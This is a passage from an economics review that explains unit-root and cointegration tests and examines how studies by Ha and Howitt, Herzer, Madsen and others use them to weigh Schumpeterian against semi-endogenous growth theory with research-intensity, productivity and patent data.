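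Herzer applied all of these tests to the American researcher share for 1981–2014, using data without interpolated values. None of the six rejected a unit root in the share itself. The ADF statistic was −0.61, against a threshold of −2.95, the DF-GLS statistic was +0.62, against −1.95, and the four Ng-Perron statistics gave the same result. All six tests rejected a unit root in the yearly changes, so Herzer classifies the share as I(1).

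Short lags cannot fully explain the disagreement with Ha and Howitt. Herzer also tested the researcher share in 19 other OECD countries together, using zero to three lags, and never rejected a unit root. The difference in period probably matters too. The years from 1950 include a steep climb that levelled off, while the share rose fairly steadily after 1981. A test with only an intercept will tend to reject a unit root in the first case and not in the second, whether or not the series has one. For the same reason, Herzer's tests cannot distinguish a unit root from a steady upward trend, though either would be a problem for Schumpeterian theory.

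Failing to reject a unit root may also mean only that there are too few data. A companion test helps because its null hypothesis is stationarity. Denis Kwiatkowski, Peter Phillips, Peter Schmidt and Yongcheol Shin published it in 1992, and economists know it by their initials, KPSS. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average, or a fitted trend, from the series.
2. Keep a running total of the deviations.
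3. Square the running totals, add them up, and scale the result for the length and variability of the series.

In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel out and their running total stays small, but with a unit root they can keep the same sign for decades and the total becomes large. A KPSS statistic above 0.463 rejects stationarity around a constant at the 5 percent level, and the threshold for stationarity around a trend is 0.146. The test also needs a lag setting to estimate variability. If the lag is too short, the test often rejects stationarity in series that return to their average slowly.

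Used together, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | KPSS does not reject stationarity | KPSS rejects stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| **ADF rejects a unit root** | Probably stationary | Neither description fits; check for breaks and lag settings |
| **ADF does not reject a unit root** | Too little information | Probably a unit root, or a trend the tests left out |

Neither Ha and Howitt nor Herzer reports a KPSS test for research intensity. The test would be particularly useful for the measures that trend upward and reject a unit root, since they may well belong in the top right cell.

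### Why a share can behave like a random walk

Research intensity, as a share of employment or GDP, cannot have a unit root over an unlimited time, because a share must lie between zero and 100 percent and a random walk eventually passes any limit. This has little bearing on fifty years of data.

Suppose research spending starts at 2.5 percent of GDP and moves up or down by 0.1 percentage points a year at random. After fifty years it will typically be about 0.7 points from where it started, still far from the limits of 0 and 100 percent. Nothing pulls it back towards an average over that period, so it behaves like a random walk, and regressions that treat it as stationary can give misleading results.

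The limits do not distinguish between the theories either, because research intensity must eventually stop rising under both. The choice between them depends on how the share behaves within the sample.

### Research spending since 2000

Ha and Howitt's best evidence for a stable research intensity was the ratio of research spending to GDP, which stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent from 1957 to 2000 and had no significant trend.

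The ratio has since risen above that range. It grew from 2.67 percent in 2012 to 3.43 percent in 2022, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that compiles the official figures. Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, uses the agency's newest data to put it at 3.39 percent in 2024, half a point above the top of a range that was only 0.8 points wide.

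Changes in measurement do not explain the rise. The largest additions to coverage listed in NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) are university research outside science and engineering, worth $7.6 billion in 2024, and research at very small firms, worth $5.7 billion in 2022. Total research spending in those years was about $900 billion or more. The most recent change lowered measured spending. In 2023, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the official definition of research, so the slight fall in the ratio since 2022 may not be real.

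The earlier stability also depended on a decline in federally funded research offsetting growth in business-funded research. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) shows that federally funded research fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2024. Business-funded research rose from below 1 percent throughout the 1960s to 2.54 percent in 2024. Federal funding is now so low that further declines could offset little growth in business research.

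The new figures weaken the case for a stable average but do not prove a unit root. A stationary series can stay away from its average for years, and the ratio may have moved to a new, higher average. Adding the recent years to Ha and Howitt's test might still be inconclusive, because the early rise would continue to influence the result. In Gowder's figures, the ratio rose by 110 percent between 1953 and 1964 and by only 22 percent over the next sixty years. A more informative test would start in the mid-1960s or allow for a break at that point.

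If the higher ratio lasts, it will be a useful test of Schumpeterian theory. The ratio rose 28 percent from 2012 to 2022. With λ = 1, productivity growth should rise by the same proportion, for example from 1.4 to 1.8 percent a year. Annual growth varies too much for a few years of data to reveal such a change.

### Breaks in trend

A series with one sudden change can look as if it has a unit root. Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year until 1973 and by 1 percent afterwards, and that shocks around this bent line die out within two or three years. If an economist fits a single straight line to the whole period, productivity will be below it at the start, above it in the middle and below it at the end. These long deviations look like shocks that never fade, so the estimate of ρ is close to one and the test fails to reject a unit root.

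Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser found in 1982 that almost all of the 14 long American economic series they studied seemed to have unit roots. But in 1989 Pierre Perron allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash and, in postwar output, a change in slope in 1973, and he rejected a unit root in most of the series. On his account, most shocks to the American economy faded and only one or two large events had permanent effects.

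Perron's method is weakened by his choosing the break dates after seeing what had happened. Even a random walk will appear to have a break if someone searches for its sharpest turn. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews (1992) therefore selected the break date as part of the test and used stricter thresholds for rejecting a unit root to allow for the search. For many of the series, they found weaker evidence against a unit root than Perron had.

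Breaks can also cause the opposite error. Stephen Leybourne, Terence Mills and Paul Newbold showed in 1998 that a break near the start of the sample can make the Dickey-Fuller test reject a true unit root far too often. American research intensity may be such a case, since its rapid growth ended about a decade into Ha and Howitt's sample. Ha and Howitt mention that the relation between research and productivity may have shifted during the period, but their unit-root tests do not allow for breaks.

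### Patent stocks

Some studies measure A by a stock of patents instead of TFP. Herzer constructed one for the United States by adding each year's new patent applications to 85 percent of the previous year's stock. He tested this series for a unit root over 1980–2014.

| Series, in logarithms | ADF statistic | Unit root rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent stock | −0.23 | No |
| Growth of the patent stock | −2.14 | No |
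| Change in that growth | −6.13 | Yes |

The patent stock tests as I(2), meaning it must be differenced twice to become stationary, while productivity is I(1). This mismatch is serious because patent-stock growth with a unit root cannot drive stationary productivity growth in the long run. A single I(2) series also cannot be cointegrated with productivity, and standard cointegration tests can mislead when a data set mixes I(1) and I(2) series.

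This result may come partly from how economists build the stock. Herzer finds that new patent applications are I(1). A stock that loses 15 percent a year is roughly a weighted average of past applications, so it should be I(1) as well. But its growth changes slowly. Because 85 percent of the stock carries over each year and the stock grows by about 3 percent a year, roughly 83 percent of a shock to its growth remains after one year. A ρ of 0.83 is hard to distinguish from one in 35 years of data, so the stock may be an I(1) series that tests as I(2).

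Other studies disagree even more widely. Herzer notes that James Ang and Jakob Madsen (2015) classified the patent stock as I(0) in data for 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, which would mean that knowledge hardly grew over 140 years.

Comparing growth rates is simpler and gives a better reason to prefer TFP. The American patent stock grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2014. Herzer calculates that, if this stock measured knowledge correctly, output per worker should have grown by 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent.

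## Testing productivity and research input for cointegration

Ha and Howitt's tests on American data for 1950–2000 favoured Schumpeterian theory. They found no long-run relation between log productivity and log research input on any of three measures of research input, while research intensity appeared stationary on all seven measures of intensity. But the missing relation is weak evidence against semi-endogenous theory, because the theory implies that productivity adjusts to research input so slowly that a test on fifty years of data would probably miss the relation.

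### What each model predicts

The semi-endogenous condition given earlier, that ln A − r × ln X is stationary, is one case of a more general condition. Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives

ln(growth of A) = ln δ + λ ln X − λβ ln Q − (1−φ) ln A

Ha and Howitt replace the left side with a straight-line approximation around average growth, g, so that the equation becomes

growth of A = constant + gλ × [ln X − β ln Q − ((1−φ)/λ) ln A] + shock

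If g is 1.4 percent and λ is one, 10 percent more research input adds about 0.13 percentage points to that year's growth. If the expression in brackets, ln X − β ln Q − ((1−φ)/λ) ln A, had a unit root, productivity growth would have one too. Productivity growth is stationary, so the expression must also be stationary. The fraction (1−φ)/λ is 1/r, so if r is one third, the coefficient on ln A is −3.

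Moving ln Q and ln A to the other side gives a regression that covers all the models:

ln X = constant + b × ln Q + c × ln A + a stationary error

Saunoris and Payne use this form in *An Empirical Note on R&D Growth Models with Regional Implications*. Each theory corresponds to particular values of b and c. Herzer works out what the theories imply for the pairs of series.

| Model | ln A and ln X | ln X and ln Q | All three series |
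|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous | Cointegrated, with a positive coefficient | Cointegrated only if research intensity is stationary | b = 0, c = 1/r, which is positive |
| Schumpeterian | Not cointegrated | Cointegrated, with a coefficient of one | b = 1, c = 0 |
| Hybrid | Cointegrated only if ln X and ln Q are too | Cointegrated only if ln A and ln X are too | b = β, between 0 and 1; c = 1/r, which is positive |

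In the Schumpeterian model φ is one, so the level of A drops out of the equation. A lucky discovery that raises productivity by 3 percent raises it permanently, and nothing restores the earlier relation between A and X. In the semi-endogenous model, the same discovery makes further progress harder, so growth stays below normal until A returns to the level that research input can support.

The values of b and c in the last column apply when the three series have a single long-run relation. If every pair is cointegrated, many combinations of the three are stationary, so the regression can't identify b and c separately.

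### The Engle-Granger test

Robert Engle, who shared the 2003 Nobel award with Granger, developed the most intuitive test with him. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, set it out in two steps. Applied to productivity and research input, it works as follows:

1. Regress ln A on ln X and a constant by ordinary least squares. The slope is an estimate of r.
2. Save the residuals, which are the yearly gaps between actual log productivity and the fitted line, and run an augmented Dickey-Fuller test on them. If the test rejects a unit root, the gaps close over time and the series are cointegrated.

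Engle and Granger start with the same regression that Granger and Newbold had called spurious, but they use only its slope and residuals and ignore its misleading t-statistics. If the series are cointegrated, the estimated slope is very accurate in long samples, because least squares minimizes the squared residuals and any slope other than the true one would leave residuals that wander without limit. Doubling the sample roughly halves the error in the slope, compared with a reduction of only about 30 percent in an ordinary regression. In short samples, the slope estimate can still be heavily biased.

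The second step needs a stricter threshold than an ordinary unit-root test because least squares picks the combination of the two series that looks most stationary, even when they are unrelated. The usual threshold would therefore find cointegration too often. With fifty observations, the 5 percent threshold is about −3.67 for the residuals of a two-series regression, compared with about −2.92 for a series that needs no estimated coefficient.

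Engle and Granger found that American consumption and income were cointegrated from 1947 to 1981. They did not find cointegration between wages and consumer prices, although both rose through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. They suggested that adding a third series, such as productivity, might produce a cointegrated relation. The hybrid model similarly implies that a test of productivity and research input may find no cointegration unless it also includes the number of products.

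### The Johansen test

Ha and Howitt used a test by the Danish statistician Søren Johansen, which does not require choosing one series as the dependent variable. It starts from a system in which last year's levels may affect this year's change in each series:

change in ln A = p₁ × ln A last year + p₂ × ln X last year + recent changes + shock

change in ln X = p₃ × ln A last year + p₄ × ln X last year + recent changes + shock

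If the series are not cointegrated, all four p coefficients are zero, because the gap between the series does not affect their later changes. If they are cointegrated, both equations contain the same combination of the two levels, such as ln X − 3 ln A, multiplied by different numbers. One of those numbers may be zero, and then only the other series adjusts.

The test then proceeds in four steps:

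1. Remove from this year's changes, and from last year's levels, whatever recent changes can explain.
2. Find the combination of levels that has the highest correlation with some combination of the changes. Call the squared correlation s₁.
3. Find the next-best combination, uncorrelated with the first, and call its squared correlation s₂.
4. Calculate the trace statistic, −T × [ln(1 − s₁) + ln(1 − s₂)], where T is the number of usable years.

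When last year's levels do not help predict this year's changes, both correlations and the statistic are close to zero. In *Determination of Cointegration Rank in the Presence of a Linear Trend*, Johansen (1991) derives the formula for any number of series. A large value of the statistic rejects the hypothesis of no cointegrating relation. The researcher can then leave out s₁ and use the remaining term to test whether there is more than one relation.

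A companion statistic, the maximum eigenvalue, uses only the largest squared correlation. According to *Multivariate models and cointegration*, teaching notes from the University of Warwick, it tests the null hypothesis against the alternative that there is exactly one more cointegrating relation.

Suppose 49 usable years give s₁ = 0.15 and s₂ = 0.07. The trace statistic is then about 11.5, below the 5 percent threshold of 15.41 for two series when the data have a trend but the relation between them does not. If s₂ stayed the same, s₁ would have to be about 0.22 to reach that threshold.

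### The bounds test

Both methods assume that every series is I(1), which is often uncertain for research input. Hashem Pesaran, Yongcheol Shin and Richard Smith published a test in 2001 that allows a mixture of I(0) and I(1) series. It regresses the yearly change in ln A on last year's levels of ln A and ln X and on recent changes in both, then uses an F-statistic to test whether the coefficients on the two levels are both zero.

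The F-statistic has two thresholds, one calculated as if all the series were I(0) and the other as if all were I(1). With one explanatory series and a large sample, they are 4.94 and 5.73 at the 5 percent level. A statistic above the upper threshold indicates a long-run relation, one below the lower threshold does not, and one in between is inconclusive. The test is not valid for I(2) series, so it would not solve the problem with patent stocks.

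### Ha and Howitt's results for productivity and research input

Ha and Howitt first checked whether three measures of log research input are I(1), as log productivity appears to be. The tests rejected a unit root at the 10 percent level but not at 5 percent for American research spending divided by productivity (−2.76) and for researchers in the five largest advanced economies. The test on American researchers (−1.90) did not reject one at either level. Ha and Howitt treated all three measures as I(1) and ran the Johansen test on each with log productivity. The standard error of c is in brackets.

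| Research input | Trace statistic | Maximum eigenvalue | c, the coefficient on ln A | Implied r = 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in five economies, 1950–2000 | 11.73 | 8.19 | −10.80 (5.09) | −0.09 |
| US researchers, 1950–2000 | 10.01 | 7.29 | 2.69 (0.41) | 0.37 |
| Productivity-adjusted US spending, 1953–2000 | 12.82 | 9.58 | 1.56 (0.51) | 0.64 |
| 5 percent threshold | 15.41 | 14.07 | | |

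None of the statistics reaches its threshold, even at the 10 percent level, where the threshold for the trace statistic is 13.33. The results hardly changed when Ha and Howitt dropped the years before 1965, 1970 or 1975 to exclude the period when growth in research input was slowing most. This offers limited reassurance because the shortened samples have as few as 26 observations.

The estimate for the five economies has the wrong sign, implying that more research lowers productivity in the long run, although both series rose for fifty years. Ha and Howitt explain that the Johansen method always produces a best-fitting combination, even if no true one exists. They also report r = 0.26 from an ordinary regression of log productivity on the same researcher series, but a well-determined relation should have the same sign under both methods.

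The other two estimates imply plausible values of r: 0.37 for American researchers and 0.64 for spending. With λ = 1, these correspond to φ = −1.69 and φ = −0.56. Ha and Howitt's productivity measure grows faster than ordinary TFP, so converting to TFP lowers the values of r to about 0.26 and 0.45.

The spending estimate also depends on dividing research spending by productivity to correct for research becoming more expensive as technology grows more complex. In terms of real research spending before that division, the estimate implies that a 1 percent rise eventually raises productivity by 1/(1 + 1.56), or 0.39 percent.

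These figures are not measurements of r. If ln X − c × ln A were stationary, it should have little overall trend. But at the average growth rates, it rose by 4.20 − 2.69 × 1.40, or 0.4 percent a year, for American researchers. For spending, it rose by 3.69 − 1.56 × 1.40, or 1.5 percent a year, enough to double X/A^c between 1953 and 2000. The standard errors are also valid only if the series are cointegrated. Even if they are, two standard errors either side of the spending estimate give a range for r of 0.39 to 1.85.

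Ha and Howitt explain the lack of cointegration by noting that the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds after 1953, while productivity growth had no significant trend. If productivity followed research input closely, its growth should have slowed too.

### Adding the size of the economy

Under the hybrid model, the two-series test might fail because it leaves out product variety. Ha and Howitt therefore added a third series for variety, Q. They used three measures of Q (employment, employment adjusted for schooling, and GDP divided by productivity) and tested each with every measure of research, which made nine tests.

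| Research input | Trace statistics | b, the coefficient on ln Q | c, the coefficient on ln A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in five economies | 34.92 to 37.29 | 1.48 to 2.09 | −1.58 to −0.91 |
| US researchers | 23.39 to 25.84 | 1.66 to 2.25 | −2.01 to −1.43 |
| Productivity-adjusted US spending | 45.36 to 48.73 | 1.10 to 1.60 | −0.98 to −0.55 |
| 5 percent threshold | 29.68 | | |

Six of the nine tests now indicate cointegration. The three tests that use American researchers as the research input give conflicting results, because the trace statistic is insignificant while the maximum eigenvalue statistic is significant at the 10 percent level. The EViews manual's *Johansen Cointegration Test* recommends resolving such conflicts by checking whether the estimated relation makes sense.

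By that standard, none of the nine relations supports semi-endogenous theory or the hybrid model. Both require c to be positive, and the hybrid model also requires b to be below one. Many of the estimates are imprecise, but every estimate of c is negative and every estimate of b is above one.

The estimates do not clearly support Schumpeterian theory either, because it requires b = 1 and c = 0. With λ = 1, the negative values of c imply that φ is between about 1.5 and 3, in which case productivity growth would accelerate without any increase in research. The estimates closest to the Schumpeterian values, b = 1.10 and c = −0.55, use research spending and GDP. Their standard errors are 0.19 and 0.46, so they are statistically compatible with the theory. But with employment as the measure of Q, b is more than two standard errors above one for all three measures of research.

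Employment, GDP and productivity all rise fairly steadily, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. An estimate of b that is too high can fit the data almost as well as the correct one if the estimate of c is too low. The results also depend on which cointegrating relation a paper tests. In *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, Kruse-Andersen (2023) tests a different relation on American data for 1953–2018 and finds evidence against the Schumpeterian model.

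### Leaving out defence and space research

Leaving out defence and space research changes the trends in favour of semi-endogenous theory. The growth rate of the total number of American researchers fell each year by about 3.1 percent of its average value, a statistically significant decline. For civilian researchers, the decline was 0.7 percent and insignificant. This is almost identical to the figure for productivity growth. Civilian research intensity has a significant upward trend on all three spending measures. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that semi-endogenous theory fits the trends better than its rival if civilian research is the right measure.

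The Johansen test still finds no cointegration. The trace statistic is 4.46 for civilian researchers and 9.12 for productivity-adjusted civilian spending, both well below the critical value of 15.41. The estimate for researchers implies r = 0.23, while the estimate for spending has the wrong sign and a standard error over six times as large as the coefficient.

Trend comparisons and cointegration tests can disagree. Two series may each grow at a steady average rate for fifty years, as civilian researchers and productivity did, while the gap between them shows no tendency to close. Comparing their trends would then suggest a stable relation, but a cointegration test would not. The same disagreement can occur when the gap does close, but only over several decades.

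Ha and Howitt conclude that the cointegration tests still favour Schumpeterian theory, because civilian research intensity remains stationary when they measure it by spending. But when they measure it by civilian researchers, neither theory passes, because the researcher share does not test as stationary.

### Why failing to find a relation is weak evidence

Ha and Howitt say that their tests do not decisively refute semi-endogenous theory, because failing to reject "no cointegration" does not show that no relation exists. How strongly this failure counts against the theory depends on the test's power, which depends on how quickly the gap between productivity and research input should close.

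The approximate equation above implies that a fraction g × (1−φ) of the gap closes each year. With average growth of 1.4 percent and Jones's rough value of −2 for φ, that fraction is 0.014 × 3, or about 4 percent a year, so half the gap would remain after 16 years. The test must therefore distinguish a series with ρ = 0.96 from one with ρ = 1, using about fifty observations. Adjustment is even slower if φ is closer to one.

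Engle and Granger simulated how often their test detects cointegration when it exists. With 100 observations and ρ = 0.9, the augmented test at the 5 percent level found it in 11 percent of samples in their simpler design, and in 61 percent in a design where each change partly repeated the change four periods earlier. Ha and Howitt had half as many observations and, if φ is −2, an adjustment less than half as fast. In data like the simpler design, their chance of detecting a true relation would be little higher than the 5 percent chance of a false positive. The Johansen test is a different procedure, but it has to detect the same slow adjustment in the same short series.

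Ha and Howitt's reply to this kind of defence is that if the transition takes more than half a century, the theory's long-run predictions have little policy relevance and the available data cannot test them. They are largely right about the data, at least for this test, but they understate the policy relevance. Half the adjustment takes 16 years, so a lasting slowdown in research would noticeably reduce productivity growth within a generation, soon enough to matter for pensions, public debt and research policy.

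### The uneven burden of proof

For both theories, the null hypothesis is that a combination of series has a unit root, and the theory passes if the test rejects it. Schumpeterian theory passed because the tests rejected a unit root in research intensity, and semi-endogenous theory failed because the tests did not reject the absence of cointegration. The first result deserves more weight than the second, because a reliable test rejects a true null hypothesis only 5 percent of the time, while a test with low power often fails to reject the null hypothesis whether it is true or false.

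Semi-endogenous theory also faces a stricter test. Schumpeterian theory fixes the coefficient between ln X and ln Q at one, so an ordinary unit-root test with a threshold of −2.92 is appropriate. Semi-endogenous theory leaves the value of r unknown, and having to estimate it makes the threshold stricter. If Ha and Howitt's seven measures of research intensity had to meet the Engle-Granger threshold of about −3.67, only three would pass. The less strict threshold is statistically correct for Schumpeterian theory because the theory specifies the coefficient in advance. But equally strong evidence could then count as a success for one theory and a failure for the other.

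Ha and Howitt also support their theory with the finding that its two exact restrictions, φ = 1 and β = 1, do not worsen its performance, whereas defenders of semi-endogenous theory can attribute a poor fit to long transitions. A theory that makes more exact predictions should gain more credit when they hold. How much credit depends on whether research intensity is stationary, which the unit-root tests leave in doubt.

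A test with cointegration as the null hypothesis would make the comparison fairer, just as the KPSS test complements the Dickey-Fuller test. Rejecting cointegration between productivity and research input in such a test would be real evidence against semi-endogenous theory. Ha and Howitt don't report one.

Errors in the research figures may also hide a true relation. Herzer points out that temporary errors have little effect on a cointegration test, but errors that accumulate can make a cointegrated pair appear unrelated. Ha and Howitt had no figures before 1965 for researchers in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. They followed Jones in assuming that each country had the same ratio of researchers to American researchers in 1950 as in 1965, and filled in the years between at a constant growth rate. If the true numbers followed a different path, the error could last for most of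 those fifteen years. This may affect the five-economy result, but it can't explain why the test on the American series had the same result.

### Why stationary research intensity cannot decide the question

Semi-endogenous theory also predicts that research intensity is stationary once the economy is on a balanced growth path. Rejecting a unit root in research intensity therefore removes an objection to Schumpeterian theory but is not evidence against semi-endogenous theory.

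A regression of productivity growth on research intensity would also show a positive coefficient under both theories, even though higher research intensity raises growth permanently in only one of them.

Herzer shows that the data favour Schumpeterian theory over the semi-endogenous and hybrid models only if research input is cointegrated with the size of the economy but not with productivity. Ha and Howitt's results match this pattern, but their evidence that research input and productivity are not cointegrated comes entirely from the test that had little chance of detecting cointegration.

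Employment data can also be used to check that second half, but only if research intensity is stationary. Research input and employment then share the same long-run path, so semi-endogenous theory implies that log productivity is also cointegrated with log employment, with r as the coefficient. Employment figures are far more complete than counts of researchers, so this test would avoid the filled-in years, but the same slow adjustment would still be a problem.

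## Why later cointegration studies disagree

Most later cointegration studies agreed with Ha and Howitt, but Herzer reached the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement comes from how economists measure research input. Most of the later evidence for Schumpeterian theory uses research spending or patents. Herzer's evidence for semi-endogenous theory uses the number of researchers, and it disappears when he uses research spending instead.

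### The studies since 2007

Jakob Madsen extended the tests to many countries in 2008. He used data for 21 OECD countries for 1965–2004, 14 for 1900–2004, and separate national series for the United States, Japan, Australia, Germany and Spain, with the German and Spanish series starting in 1870. Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010) used British data going back to 1620. Ang and Madsen tested China, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan in *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain The Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production* (2009, published in a journal in 2011).

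Two studies returned to American data, one by Saunoris and Payne and one by Sedgley and Elmslie (2010). Others used industry data, because the growth models describe firms and sectors rather than whole economies. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* (Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya, 2014) covered ten manufacturing industries in Canada, Finland, France, Italy, Spain and the United States. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* (Fedderke and Liu, 2016) combined data on those industries with two other data sets. Herzer reviews all of these studies, and their main results follow.

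| Study | Data | Research input | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen | OECD panels and five national series, 1870–2004 at the longest | Patents or spending | Research input follows the size of the economy; weak evidence that it follows TFP |
| Madsen, Ang and Banerjee | Britain, 1620–2006 | Patents | Patents per head are stationary |
| Sedgley and Elmslie | United States, 1951–2000 | None; patents measure ideas | Growth of ideas follows growth of capital per worker, with no second relation to population growth |
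| Ang and Madsen | Six Asian economies, 1953–2006 | Spending or research workers | Research intensity is mostly stationary; little evidence that research input follows TFP |
| Saunoris and Payne | United States, 1960–2007 | Spending | Spending rises about one for one with the size of the economy |
| Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues | Ten industries in six countries, 1979–2001 | Spending | Spending and TFP are cointegrated; research intensity has a unit root |
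| Fedderke and Liu | 13 countries, 1996–2010; 25 South African industries, 1973–1993; the same OECD industries | Productivity-adjusted spending | The first two data sets favour Schumpeterian theory, the OECD industries semi-endogenous theory |

Madsen's evidence was stronger over time than across countries. Saunoris and Payne note that his comparisons between countries were less favourable to Schumpeterian theory.

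Herzer's 2022 review in the *Review of Economics* covers 17 studies, some from before 2007 and some without cointegration tests. By his count, nine favour Schumpeterian models and three favour a hybrid. Three fit none of the models, one counts only against semi-endogenous theory, and one supports it.

The count makes support for Schumpeterian theory look broader than it is, because Madsen is an author of five of the nine favourable studies. Some of the classifications are also Herzer's own. Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues conclude that their results strongly support semi-endogenous theory, but Herzer places their study among those whose results fit no model.

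Their estimates justify his decision. When Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues relate log TFP to log research spending, the coefficient is 0.15. When they first divide spending by TFP, it is −0.07. These cannot both be right, because if a 1 percent rise in spending raises TFP by 0.15 percent, then spending divided by TFP rises by 0.85 percent, and the second coefficient should be 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The same data fit Schumpeterian theory no better. The theory predicts that research spending rises one for one with industry size, but the coefficient is 0.49 on one measure of size and close to zero on the other three.

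Studies since Herzer's first draft still disagree. Kruse-Andersen's results for the United States favour semi-endogenous theory. Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth*, considers both possibilities still open after three decades of theory and evidence, and builds a model in which both mechanisms operate together.

### How strong the Schumpeterian results are

Saunoris and Payne used the regression that covers all the models, ln X = constant + b × ln Q + c × ln A. Schumpeterian theory requires b = 1 and c = 0. In their three versions, b is between 1.10 and 1.29 and c between −0.52 and −0.78, and none of these estimates differs significantly from the Schumpeterian value. The tests also clearly indicate cointegration. These results are better evidence for the theory than Ha and Howitt's own three-variable regressions, where several estimates of b are significantly above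 one.

However, the estimates of c are too imprecise to exclude a hybrid. In the version that measures the size of the economy by productivity times employment, the standard error of c is 1.72, so the two-standard-error range is about −4.2 to 2.7. A hybrid model with b = 0.5 and c = 2 is within two standard errors of both estimates. The results do count against the pure semi-endogenous model, which requires b = 0.

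The Asian results are weaker than Ang and Madsen suggest. They use seven statistics by the econometrician Peter Pedroni, which test a panel of countries for cointegration. Six of them indicate cointegration only when they are strongly negative, and the seventh only when it is strongly positive. Ang and Madsen also count several large positive values among the six as evidence of cointegration. Without those values, the numbers of significant statistics at the 5 percent level are:

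| Pair of series | Significant statistics, out of seven |
|---|---|
| TFP and research spending | 0 |
| TFP and research workers | 0 |
| Research spending and GDP | 4 |
| Research spending and TFP × labour | 4 |
| Research workers and labour | 2 |
| Research workers and labour adjusted for schooling | 1 |

The correction removes the little support these statistics gave to semi-endogenous theory, but it also shows that the support for Schumpeterian theory comes mainly from research spending. A separate panel test by Chihwa Kao is more favorable to the theory, indicating cointegration for three of the last four pairs.

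Even where the number of research workers follows the labour force, it does so very slowly. Ang and Madsen estimate that 1.1 percent of any gap closes each year, so half of it would remain after 63 years, which is longer than their sample. Ha and Howitt rejected slow adjustment as a defence of semi-endogenous theory, and their objection applies here too. Adjustment between spending and GDP is faster, at 3.6 percent a year.

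### Patents as ideas and as research

Some of these studies use patents to measure research input, and others use them to measure the ideas that research produces. The difference matters because the theories disagree about how much research it takes to produce ideas.

The British study uses patents as a proxy for research input and treats the finding that patents per head are stationary as evidence for Schumpeterian theory. If patents are instead an output of research, the finding shows only that the British produced inventions at a steady rate per person, not whether each invention took more and more work. The finding also conflicts with another result in the same study. According to Herzer, the estimated long-run coefficient between patents and population differs from one, in which case patents per head should not be stationary.

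Madsen, Ang and Banerjee also argue against semi-endogenous theory by counting cointegrating relations. They tested income per head, patents, the ratio of capital to output, and two terms for land and labour, and found up to four relations, though they thought the theory allowed only one. Herzer replies that the theory allows more than one. Any variable that is stationary by itself counts as a relation, and the ratio of capital to output is stationary on a balanced growth path. If the share of land in income is stationary too, the theory can allow four relations.

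Sedgley and Elmslie measured the growth of ideas by the growth of the American patent stock, and their test assumes constant research intensity. Under that assumption, semi-endogenous theory predicts that the growth of ideas, of capital per worker and of population all move together in the long run, giving two cointegrating relations among the three series. Schumpeterian theory predicts that only the growth of ideas and of capital per worker move together. They found one relation, as Schumpeterian theory predicts.

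But capital per worker grows at the same rate as technology in nearly every growth model, including those that do not explain technology, so the relation they found is no evidence for Schumpeterian theory. This is why Herzer counts the study only as evidence against its rival. The growth rate of the patent stock had a unit root in their data, as it did in Herzer's, which is another reason to doubt that the patent stock is a good measure of ideas.

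Direct estimates of φ from patents have a further problem. Ang and Madsen regress the log of new patent applications on the log of the patent stock and on research, and find φ very close to one, as Schumpeterian theory requires. The way they construct the stock makes this result likely whatever the true value. Suppose applications grow by 5 percent a year and the stock depreciates by 15 percent a year. New applications then always equal about 20 percent of the previous year's stock, so a 1 percent larger stock goes with 1 percent more applications even if existing knowledge makes discovery much harder.

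Some of these weaknesses affect both sides. The only one of the 17 studies that supports semi-endogenous theory, by Francesco Venturini (2012), also depends on patents. Its dependent variable is the ratio of new patents to the patent stock in 12 American manufacturing industries, and it does not test whether that ratio is stationary.

### Filled-in research figures

Ang and Madsen's panel covers 54 years, but Asian research figures do not exist for much of that time. Counts of Chinese research workers are missing for 24 years, so Ang and Madsen predicted them from the number of science graduates. They had no Korean figures before 1967 and no Singaporean figures before 1970, so they predicted both from the common movement of the data for China, India, Japan and Taiwan. Taiwan's figures before 1970 were also predictions. The Singaporean series therefore contains almost no information about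 research in Singapore for its first 17 years.

Lasting errors in such figures may be one reason these studies rarely find a relation between productivity and research. Filled-in figures can also make a relation appear where none exists. The number of science graduates tends to grow with a country's population and income, so estimates of Chinese research based on graduate numbers may follow the size of the economy more closely than actual research did.

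The same problem affects a study of India by Madsen, Saxena and Ang (2010), which Herzer also counts as favouring Schumpeterian theory. Between 1950 and 1990 its researcher counts were available only every ten years, so only five of the 41 years have actual counts. All the study's measures of research intensity tested as stationary except researchers' share of employment.

Poor early data cannot explain all of the Asian results. Ang and Madsen repeated their growth regressions for 1966–2005, 1971–2005 and 1976–2005, and research intensity remained significant in each period, including the last, for which nearly all the figures are actual data. They do not report a similar check for the cointegration tests.

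### Growth regressions that leave out the long-run relation

Several of the studies add a regression of the following kind to their cointegration tests:

growth of A = constant + p × ln(X/Q) + q × growth of X

Madsen used it in 2008, and Ang and Madsen adopted a version of it, as did Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues. They take a positive p as support for Schumpeterian theory, and a positive q with p at zero as support for semi-endogenous theory. Madsen found that p was positive and significant in most of his regressions, and that q was usually insignificant or negative.

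We should expect a small q even if semi-endogenous theory is true. In the short run, growth depends on how far productivity is below the level that research can support, and the regression omits that gap.

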